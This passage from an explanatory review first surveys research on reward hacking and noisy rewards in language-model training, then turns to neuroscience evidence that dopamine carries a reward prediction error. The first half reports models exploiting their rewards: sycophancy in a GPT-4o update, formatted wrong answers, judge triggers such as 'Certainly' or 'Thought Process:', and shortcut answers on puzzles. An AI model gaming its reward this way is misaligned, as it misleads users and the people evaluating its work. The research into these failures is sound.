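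The same calculation ranked the edits by how much they would widen or narrow the gap between proxy and gold scores. The ranking was nearly perfect over the first 30 training steps, with a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, real upgrades to the reward model had kept their order, but the order of the edits that the researchers had planted for the experiment had reversed, so a short trial run can favour the wrong repair.

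### Trusting some scores less than others

In policy-gradient training, an answer becomes more probable if its advantage (its score minus the group's average) is positive, and less probable if it is negative. Ono and colleagues argue that advantages with the wrong sign cause much reward hacking, and their method reduces the influence of answers whose advantage would be easy to flip from one sign to the other.

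The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features h by a list of weights w. The smallest change in w that could flip the sign of an answer's advantage A is

Δ = |A| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features)

The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how wrong the weights might be. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two answers both have an advantage of +0.5. The first answer's features are at a distance of 2 from the average, so Δ = 0.5/2 = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.6 and the advantage becomes +0.3. The second answer is unusual, with features at a distance of 10, so Δ = 0.5/10 = 0.05 and the multiplier is −1. Its advantage becomes −0.5, so training makes that answer less likely.

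The method needs only one reward model and no access to its training data. In most of Ono and colleagues' tests on summaries and general instructions, it beat the alternatives, including an ensemble, as scored by a gold model. But it accounts only for errors in the reward model's last layer. If the features don't distinguish flattery from quality, a flattering answer can still get a large advantage whose sign is robust to those errors.

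Beigi and colleagues instead train a second network to recognise exploitation. In the first stage, a "hacker" policy learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model, while an "auditor" learns to use the reward model's internal activity to tell the hacker's answers from good ones. The hacker also gets reward when the auditor mistakes its answers for good ones, so both improve. In the second stage, ordinary training multiplies each score by the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, an answer that scores 4 but has an estimated 10% chance of being genuine gets a reward of 0.4.

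In the table, the auditor removed nearly all of the increase in sycophancy and barely reduced helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers without an auditor worked less well, so the benefit didn't come only from having examples of attacks. The results were similar for the two other language models tested. A hacker trained only to game programming tests also became 22.5% more sycophantic.

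These figures come from the group that designed the auditor, and gaming still rose from 3.8% to 18.4%. The auditor is also a learned function that stays fixed while the policy trains, so a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. Beigi and colleagues expect the auditor to be robust to ordinary training because it was trained against a dedicated hacker, which is plausible for the kinds of exploit the hacker found.

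### Adding rewards together

Adding rewards to keep an easily exploited one in check can fail even when every reward is sensible, as Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

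The model had learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong answers. These earn 2 out of 3, and a correct answer in the same form would earn 3, but format and length are much easier to learn than accuracy. Once nearly every answer in a group is wrong, the model can learn little about accuracy from GRPO.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy raises the weight of any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving. On three mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55.9% accuracy before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive ones. Its format score was 70.2% with adaptive weights and 94.4% with fixed ones, a reasonable trade-off if correct answers matter most. However, the method doesn't check whether a reward measures the right thing, so it would put more weight on a misleading reward if that reward lagged behind.

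### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had trouble with a combination of rewards in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

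OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no curve of true quality against training, so the case doesn't establish that the model had passed a peak like the ones Gao and colleagues measured. The case does fit the problem that their experiment left out, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

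OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. The new model did well in automated evaluations, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good.

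## How much noise in the reward learning can tolerate

A learner can find the better option even when the reward is often wrong. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, analysed the choices of 292 people who repeatedly picked one of two options. One option paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the odds occasionally swapped. Although single outcomes were often misleading, 99.3% of people settled on the better option again after a swap, taking about ten trials on average.

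These errors were random, in that nothing people did could make the worse option yield a reward more often. Random error mostly slows learning, but when an agent can influence the error, it can also learn to cause it. For example, a chatbot can repeatedly earn mistaken rewards by flattering its users.

### Random errors in a pass-or-fail reward

Suppose an answer's true reward r* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A checker passes a wrong answer with probability f, the false-positive rate, and fails a right one with probability g, the false-negative rate. A wrong answer then earns f on average and a right one earns 1 − g. One formula covers both:

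average reward = f + (1 − f − g) · r*

If a wrong answer is rewarded with probability f = 0.1 and a right answer goes unrewarded with probability g = 0.2, wrong answers average a reward of 0.1 and right ones 0.8. The baseline removes f, because f adds the same amount to every answer's average reward. This leaves the true reward scaled to 70%, so updates still favor right answers on average.

The factor 1 − f − g is usually written J. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model still learns if J is positive, stagnates if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative, and more compute doesn't help in the last two cases.

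Learning is moderately slower when J = 0.7. If about half the attempts are right, the random part of each update is about as large as before, while the useful part is 70% as large. The ratio of signal to noise grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so the learner needs about 1/0.7² ≈ 2 times as many to reach the same ratio.

With a KL penalty, noise can also lower the final result. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, so shrinking the reward has the same effect as raising β. Suppose a model starts with 20% of its answers right and β = 0.5. The best policy gets 65% right with a perfect checker, but only 50% with the noisy checker.

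False positives often harm learning more than false negatives at the same J, as *Rate or Fate?* reports for language models and *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports for agents rewarded by a vision-language model. For language models, one likely reason is that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose 20% of answers are right and the groups are large. With a perfect checker, the average normalized rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2.5. If J falls to 0.7, the gap is 2.0 when all the errors are false negatives (g = 0.3) and 1.4 when they are all false positives (f = 0.3). On easy problems, where 80% of answers are right, the gap is instead 1.4 with the false negatives and 2.0 with the false positives.

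### When the error rate depends on style

Now suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong answers written in a plain style but 60% of wrong answers that open with a confident phrase. In either style, the judge passes 80% of right answers, and the model is right 20% of the time.

Plain answers earn 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 on average, and answers with the phrase earn 0.64. Adding the phrase gains 0.40, while raising accuracy from 20% to 30% would gain only 0.07. Once every answer has the phrase, J has fallen from 0.7 to 0.2, so accuracy improves much more slowly. If the judge passed every answer with the phrase, J would be zero and correct answers would earn no more than wrong ones.

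The baseline can't remove this error, because it subtracts the same amount from both styles. A test before training could also miss this error. If only 1% of the model's wrong answers contained the phrase, the overall false-positive rate would be 10.5%.

### How often real checkers are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. Its figures for three mathematics checkers give very different values of J.

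| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model acting as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last row comes from a different set of answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Fixed rules for checking answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", while test suites more often err by passing incorrect programs.

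An engineer who knows f and g can undo the shrinkage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace each reward r with (r − f)/(1 − f − g). With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14, so right answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0. Another version needs only g, which they estimate by sending a sample of rejected answers to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

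Both corrections assume that the checker's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers violate this assumption, although their method still helped in tests where the errors depended on the answer's format. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

### Training with random errors

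Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems and corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they inverted the results for a whole group of answers at once with probability p. With no corruption, the trained model's programs scored 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. The score stayed within 0.01 of that with p up to 20%, was 0.02 lower at 30%, and dropped substantially from 40%. The estimates of the small losses are imprecise, since the confidence interval at 20% runs from 0.029 lower to 0.018 higher.

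Inverting the rewards of a whole group flips the sign of GRPO's advantages for that group, so inverting groups with probability p multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2p. Inverting the rewards of individual answers seems to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, against 0.891 for whole groups, though individual inversion was run only twice. GRPO's rescaling probably explains much of the difference. If all eight answers in a group are right, inverting all of them leaves every advantage at zero, but inverting only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, which is pure noise.

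Another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey inverted the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, so J was 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards inverted, although J = 0.4 should only have slowed learning. In a study with a fixed training length and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending partly on the model. The error rate that learning can tolerate therefore varies with the model and training setup.

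### Training with errors a model can exploit

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments that planted specific faults in a checker for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi give the results.

| Fault in the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Passes wrong answers that open with "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes wrong answers that contain "python" | 0.6% |

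The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger gained. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted these outcomes well.

Models also learn to exploit faults in the reward that nobody planted. In one run with a language model as judge, 94% of the answers ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge passed. Retraining the judges on the strings that had fooled them prevented these collapses, but a new search found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

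Errors that depend on the question are less harmful if the model can't exploit them for extra reward. Incomplete tests for short programs raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Wrong answer keys can still lower accuracy, especially if they contain mistakes the model already tends to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of questions had such keys, and by 9.8 points when all the keys were wrong.

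### Learning from random rewards

A reward decided by a coin toss has f = g = 0.5, so J = 0 and the model should learn nothing. But when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with such a reward in *Spurious Rewards*, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
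| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers in the third row were often close to the right ones, so rewarding them may have mostly meant rewarding sound reasoning. That can't explain the result when rewards were assigned by coin toss.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to *clipping*, a standard part of GRPO. The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of answers and ignores any change that would move a token's probability more than, say, 20% from its value when the model wrote the batch. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit is 1.08, which is above any possible probability. Clipping can therefore block decreases in this token's probability but never increases. Random changes then no longer average zero, and behaviors that were already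 common become more common.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. If random rewards help by strengthening a useful tendency to write code, that would explain why they generally failed to help the Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this tendency or used code badly.

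When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. The paper's first version left the exact mechanism open, but the 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

Other researchers disagree. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test questions before. It completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newly made benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the switch to memorised answers in particular layers of the network. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping is too weak to supply a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

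Clipping and memorisation could both contribute, since clipping could strengthen a habit of recalling answers as well as a habit of writing code. Memorisation fits one of Shao and colleagues' own results especially well. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for right answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Whatever the mechanism, a reward set by coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the gains must have come from the model and the algorithm. When a model learns well despite a noisy reward, part of its improvement may therefore come from something other than the reward. This affects much of the evidence on noise, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including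 a random reward as a control.

### An accurate reward can be too flat

A reward can also rank every answer correctly and still produce very slow learning. For the single unit in Williams's proof, the slope of the expected reward is proportional to r₁ − r₀. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 rank two actions in the same order as scores of 1 and 0, but the slope is one hundredth as large.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version for language models. They measure the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales with this variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum tenfold, however accurately the reward model ranks answers.

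The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a large reward model in place of the true reward. All rewards in the table are on the same overall scale, and accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on the standard dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
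| Perfect ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

An artificially compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one imperfect model worked better than the true reward. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the standard dataset correlated at −0.51. These correlations are based on only a few reward models, including the compressed one.

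Variance helps only if the reward is accurate enough. In another test, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. GRPO's rescaling would enlarge small differences between scores, along with any errors in them.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can give nearly equal scores to another policy's answers. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues' benchmark predicted how well reward models pick the best of 16 answers much better than it predicted the results of training with them. Picking the best answer depends only on how the scores rank the answers, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

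### What "robust" should mean

If "robust" means tolerating random errors, engineers should compare rewards by their values of J. Fixed rules have the advantage over learned judges in mathematics, where they accept an average of 86% to 93% of right answers and very few wrong ones. On general science questions they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers, so a good learned judge could do better.

To resist exploitation, a reward needs few false positives that the agent can trigger, even if its overall error rate is higher. Fixed rules usually have the advantage here too, because a model can't earn reward when a rule wrongly rejects its answer. They lose this advantage when they check something easier than the real task. On one set of logic puzzles, the checker tested only whether a model's answer gave the right labels, and one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule for them on up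 to 74% of the hard puzzles.

Learned reward models distinguish between a policy's attempts better than pass-or-fail checks, which give no signal when every attempt fails. A reward model can give partial credit, and engineers can train it on the policy's own answers. But it may become less accurate as the policy improves. One learned judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

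Engineers should therefore measure f and g on the policy's latest answers, and separately for answers that differ in features such as length and opening phrase. They can also combine the two kinds of reward. In one system, a small language model rechecks only the answers that a fixed rule rejects. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, but the system's developers didn't report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

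## The evidence that dopamine broadcasts a reward prediction error

Neuroscientists have to infer the brain's teaching signal from experiments, whereas engineers write the code that computes the number used to train a language model. To be a global scalar teaching signal, dopamine must encode the prediction error, cause learning, reach a great many connections, and carry the same message to all of them. The evidence for the first two conditions is strong and the anatomy fits the third, but the fourth is much more doubtful.

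### Recordings from monkeys

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed earlier recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys and compared them with the temporal-difference algorithm. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped below its usual level just when the juice would have arrived.

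| Moment | If the neurons signalled reward | If they signalled value | If they signalled the prediction error | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | Burst | No change | Burst | Burst |
| Light, after training | No change | Rise that lasts until the juice | Burst | Burst |
| Juice after the light | Burst | Return to usual rate | No change | No change |
| No juice after the light | No change | Return to usual rate | Dip | Dip |

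The dip came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so the brain must keep track of when juice is due. Schultz and colleagues' model tracked the time with a separate internal signal for each moment after the light, each with its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents time in this way, so the model's accurate timing depends heavily on the assumption that it does.

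The recordings also suggested that the neurons carry a single number. Most of them responded similarly, and they fired similar bursts for a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water did not produce these bursts.

### How closely the firing follows the formula

*Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) describes more demanding tests. In a task with several steps, the chance of reward rose towards the end, so the discounted total of future rewards was highest in the middle. Dopamine neurons' responses closely followed the temporal-difference error calculated from these totals.

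Dopamine neurons also responded less to a cue when the juice it predicted would come later, as discounting requires, but a constant γ doesn't describe the decline well. In a related experiment on monkeys' choices, juice after 4 seconds was worth 75% as much as juice after 2 seconds. If every extra 2 seconds cut the value by the same proportion, juice would be worth 42% after 8 seconds and 13% after 16. The measured values were 50% and 25%.

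Negative errors are harder to measure than positive ones. Dopamine neurons normally fire only about three to five times a second. They can triple that rate after a good surprise, but they can only lower it to zero. At four spikes a second, the average gap between spikes is a quarter of a second, so a brief pause in one neuron is hard to tell from an ordinary gap. Schultz argues that the length of the pause reflects the size of the negative error, and that the pause is a powerful signal because almost all the neurons pause together.

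A learner changes its value estimate by αδ, the learning rate times the reward prediction error, so dopamine could carry either δ alone or the whole product. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, tested which it carries in rats that adjusted their learning rate according to how uncertain they were. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of a deep brain structure called the striatum, encoded the error but did not vary with the learning rate, so something other than the amount of dopamine released there must set α.

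### Why dopamine ramps up before a predictable reward

When an animal runs towards a reward it knows well, dopamine often rises steadily along the way. This ramp is hard for the theory to explain because it looks like the value V rather than the prediction error δ. With γ = 0.9, the values of successive positions might be 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each is 0.9 times the next, so δ is zero at every step.

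Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether dopamine signals value or reward prediction error by suddenly moving mice forward in a virtual corridor. A value signal would have jumped to a higher level and kept ramping up from there. Dopamine instead showed a brief extra burst that was larger for longer jumps, as expected of a prediction error.

This still leaves the question of why an error persists in a familiar place. One explanation is that the brain has two ways of estimating value. A fast system works out values from knowledge of the surroundings, such as the distance to the goal, while a slow system stores values learned by trial and error. The fast system helps to train the slow one:

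δ = r + γ[½V_fast(s′) + ½V_slow(s′)] − V_slow(s)

The equal weights are only an example. Suppose the fast system has already learned the four values above, but the slow system's estimates are all still zero. The error then ramps up as the animal enters each position, from 0.33 to 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. Once the slow system learns the values too, the ramp disappears. Guru and colleagues (2020) found that ramps faded after long training on a straight track and returned when the rewards at its ends changed.

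The last term has to contain only the slow system's estimate, because including the fast estimate would cancel much of the error needed to train the slow system. The explanation also depends on a fast system whose workings it doesn't specify, so it shows that ramps are compatible with a prediction error but doesn't establish that they are one.

Other evidence does suggest that dopamine responses reflect knowledge of how a task works. Schultz describes a task in which reward became more likely after each unrewarded trial. A learner that relied only on recent rewards would expect reward less and less, and be more surprised when it came. The dopamine response to reward instead shrank as the run of unrewarded trials grew longer.

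### "Dopamine neurons" in a language model

Recordings can show that a signal tracks the reward prediction error without showing that it causes learning. A useful comparison is *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), which looks for prediction errors inside language models, where a "neuron" is one of the many numbers that make up the model's internal state.

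Researchers divided a model's answer into paragraphs. At each break, they had the model finish the answer many times to estimate its chance of success, as many process reward models do. The prediction error for a paragraph was roughly the change in this estimate. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict these errors from the model's internal state. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the neurons. The activity of one of these "dopamine neurons" peaked when the model found a crucial step and dropped when it made a logical mistake.

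These neurons meet the first condition at best. The researchers trained the probe to find prediction errors, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Switching off early-layer neurons that predicted value made the later "dopamine neurons" worse at predicting errors, which is some evidence of a connected system. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary.

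More importantly, Xu and colleagues used these neurons to guide a search among possible lines of reasoning, not to change the model's weights. The search can improve an answer, but the weights stay fixed while the model writes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes them afterwards, using an external reward and backpropagation. The modulator in Miconi and colleagues' networks, by contrast, does change connections, so it is a teaching signal even if it doesn't equal the prediction error.

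### Making dopamine neurons fire

To show that dopamine causes learning, researchers have to change dopamine activity and see whether learning changes. Early evidence came from rats that pressed a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways, often in preference to food, and from drugs that blocked dopamine receptors and slowed learning. But the drugs act for much longer than a burst of dopamine neuron firing, and an electrode also excites other nearby cells.

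Optogenetics is more precise. Researchers use a virus to give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then make them fire with flashes of light. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* reports that activating dopamine neurons with 200-millisecond pulses, about as long as their natural response to a reward, is enough to reinforce an action, though the researchers didn't know how many spikes each pulse produced.

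Stimulation can also give value to a cue. In *Stimulation of VTA dopamine inputs to LH upregulates orexin neuronal activity*, mice repeatedly received a tone and a light together with stimulation of their dopamine neurons, and over several sessions the cue itself came to trigger dopamine release.

Stimulation with light can release more dopamine than any natural reward would, as *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* warns. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) therefore matched the strength of the stimulation to each mouse's response to a drop of water. One odour preceded stimulation on 75% of trials, and another never did. The mice came to make more anticipatory facial movements after the first odour.

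The animals' dopamine system also developed all the usual signs of a prediction error. Dopamine rose after the odour, rose less after stimulation that the odour predicted, and dipped when the predicted stimulation didn't come. The learned responses were about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The stimulation affected fibres in one small area on one side of the brain, so a weak effect isn't surprising, but it may also have lacked something else that normally accompanies a reward.

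### The time window for strengthening a connection

Under a three-factor rule, dopamine strengthens only connections that were active shortly before it arrived. Yagishita and colleagues tested this in slices of mouse nucleus accumbens (*A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, 2014). A *dendritic spine* is a tiny bump where a neuron receives input from another neuron. Larger spines generally have stronger connections.

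The experiment controlled each factor in the rule separately.

| Part of the rule | How the researchers supplied it |
|---|---|
| Sending neuron's activity, x | A laser released the neurotransmitter glutamate at a single spine |
| Receiving neuron's activity, y | An electrode made the neuron fire three times, just after the glutamate |
| Modulator, M | Blue light made dopamine fibres release dopamine throughout the slice |

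The experimenters paired glutamate with firing ten times in a second and released dopamine with a 0.3-second train of light pulses at various delays. After 15 rounds, the spines had grown substantially only if the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the pairing began.

If the delay is measured from the *end* of the pairing, as Gerstner and colleagues prefer, dopamine still worked after 1 second but not after 4 seconds. It also failed if it came 2 seconds too early. We would expect this from an eligibility trace with τ of about 1 second, which would have only 2% of its strength left after 4 seconds. It also agrees with the theorists' prediction of 0.2 to 2 seconds.

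The result was puzzling at first because a 0.3-second burst of dopamine can keep an enzyme called protein kinase A active for more than a minute. Yagishita's doctoral thesis explains how the spine can still detect a delay of seconds. The neuron's activity briefly primes another enzyme, which makes a messenger molecule when dopamine arrives. When primed, this enzyme makes enough of the messenger to switch on protein kinase A. Otherwise, the thin branch of the neuron breaks the messenger down too quickly. The primed enzyme behaves like the trace e, and dopamine like M.

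These experiments support the part of the rule that strengthens recently active connections. They added bursts of dopamine but didn't test dips, so they don't show that a negative error weakens the same connections. In slices of cortex, He and colleagues (2015) found that noradrenaline strengthened eligible connections and serotonin weakened them. Gerstner and colleagues point out that a brain could use two chemicals to represent positive and negative values of M, so that neither would need to fall below its usual level.

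The traces also varied in length. In the cortex, the trace for strengthening lasted 5 to 10 seconds and the one for weakening about 3 seconds. In slices of hippocampus, a region important for memory, dopamine could still reverse a weakening when it arrived a minute later. The rule's general form therefore seems to apply more widely than any single value of τ.

### A circuit that calculates the error

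To broadcast a prediction error, dopamine neurons need the difference between value now and value a moment ago. Campbell and colleagues found a circuit that may supply this difference. It links dopamine neurons with striatal neurons that carry D1 dopamine receptors.

During the odour training, the D1 neurons gradually responded more strongly to the odour that predicted stimulation, but they did not respond directly to dopamine release. A value estimate should behave this way, because it predicts reward rather than responding to it. Neurons with the D2 receptor did not show this change.

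The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons in mice that had received no training. If the D1 neurons' activity over five moments is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, with γ = 0.9 and no reward, the temporal-difference formula gives +0.9 at the start, −0.1 at each of the next two steps and −1 at the end. Dopamine followed the same pattern, with a burst when stimulation began, a level slightly below normal while it continued, and a dip when it stopped. It also matched the formula when the stimulation gradually increased or decreased.

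A model with a single temporal-difference step explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release in held-out data. A model without this step did worse, and adding more steps didn't help. The formula with γ below 1 also fitted better than a simple rate of change, which would have returned to zero during steady stimulation. The circuit turned changes in the D1 neurons' activity into errors even in these untrained mice, so learning may only have to determine which cues activate those neurons.

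The best estimate of γ was 0.53 per second, so a reward one second later would count for about half as much. One earlier study estimated 0.56 from recordings of mice waiting for rewards, but another found about 0.9. Campbell and colleagues propose that the balance between excitation and inhibition in this circuit sets γ. If so, the balance could help explain why some animals are more patient than others, though the researchers did not test this.

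In a further experiment with natural rewards, researchers temporarily silenced part of the nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. The dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour and much more to the expected water, but their response to unexpected water did not change. These results fit the loss of a value estimate that the neurons normally subtract.

It is still unclear how the circuit works. D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, yet the initial effect of stimulating them is to excite dopamine neurons. They may inhibit other neurons that normally suppress the dopamine neurons. The study was still a preprint on the laboratory's website in July 2026.

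In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, outside researchers described further limitations. Kauê Costa said the case would be stronger if stimulation changed the animals' choices and not just their facial movements. He also noted that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. Nathaniel Daw, who praised the study, said it is still unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth and how different areas use the prediction error.

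Vijay Namboodiri said that the results don't completely rule out his rival theory, ANCCR, in which dopamine signals whether one event is likely to have caused another. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which also produced Campbell and colleagues' study, reports evidence against that theory. Mice's dopamine response to a cue for reward fell when they received extra rewards without warning, but not when a different cue announced the extra rewards. ANCCR did not predict this difference. Temporal-difference models could explain it if the time between trials had its own value, because unannounced rewards would raise that value and make the cue less of an improvement.

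### How far dopamine reaches

The dopamine neurons in these experiments have their cell bodies in two small midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and send fibres to the striatum and frontal cortex. According to Gerstner and colleagues, the fibres branch widely, so a burst reaches many neurons and connections at about the same time. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, calls this a "global reward signal".

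A small group of dopamine neurons serves far more connections, so dopamine can't give each connection its own number the way backpropagation does for each parameter. But we can't tell from the wiring alone whether the whole group sends one number or many. Schultz and colleagues suggested in 1997 that inputs from many brain regions converge on the dopamine neurons and merge into one number there, but this was part of their model and they had not measured it.

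Dopamine's effect also differs between brain regions. In experiments by He and colleagues, it helped strengthen connections in frontal cortex but had no effect in visual cortex.

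## The evidence that dopamine carries several signals, or something other than an error

The standard theory claims that dopamine broadcasts a single number across the brain and that this number is a prediction error. Either claim could be false without the other, since dopamine could send different prediction errors to different regions, or much the same signal everywhere that encodes something other than an error. The evidence that dopamine carries more than one signal is now hard to dispute. The evidence that it doesn't carry an error at all is weaker, though some of it is still hard to explain with the standard theory.

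### Dopamine neurons in a virtual maze

Engelhard and colleagues (2019) trained mice to run along a virtual corridor in which towers appeared briefly on the left and right. At the end, a mouse got a reward for turning towards the side with more towers. The researchers imaged about 300 individual dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Some neurons responded to the towers and others to the mouse's position or movements, although most responded in much the same way to reward. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton theorist who worked on the data, had assumed that the standard theory would explain the data, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*.

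Daw and his colleagues have since proposed that each neuron calculates a prediction error from its own part of the evidence. Suppose the value estimate is the sum of V₁ from the mouse's position, V₂ from the towers on the left and V₃ from the towers on the right. With N such contributions, the error for neuron i is

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

The table gives an example with N = 3 and γ = 1. Just before the reward is due, the contributions are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.

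| Moment | Position neuron | Left-tower neuron | Right-tower neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tower on the left raises V₂ from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| A reward of 1 arrives | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.40 |
| No reward arrives | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.60 |

In the corridor, the neurons respond differently because each follows its own feature. At the end, the reward changes all their responses by the same amount, 0.33. Their errors also add up to the standard prediction error, so if dopamine mixes thoroughly after its release, every connection receives that single error. Variation among the neurons therefore doesn't prove that different connections receive different signals.

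If the tower neurons signal errors and not just the sight of a tower, they should respond more to a tower on the side that already has more towers, because another tower there makes a rewarded choice more likely. A reanalysis of the recordings found this pattern. But Joshua Dudman of Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively.

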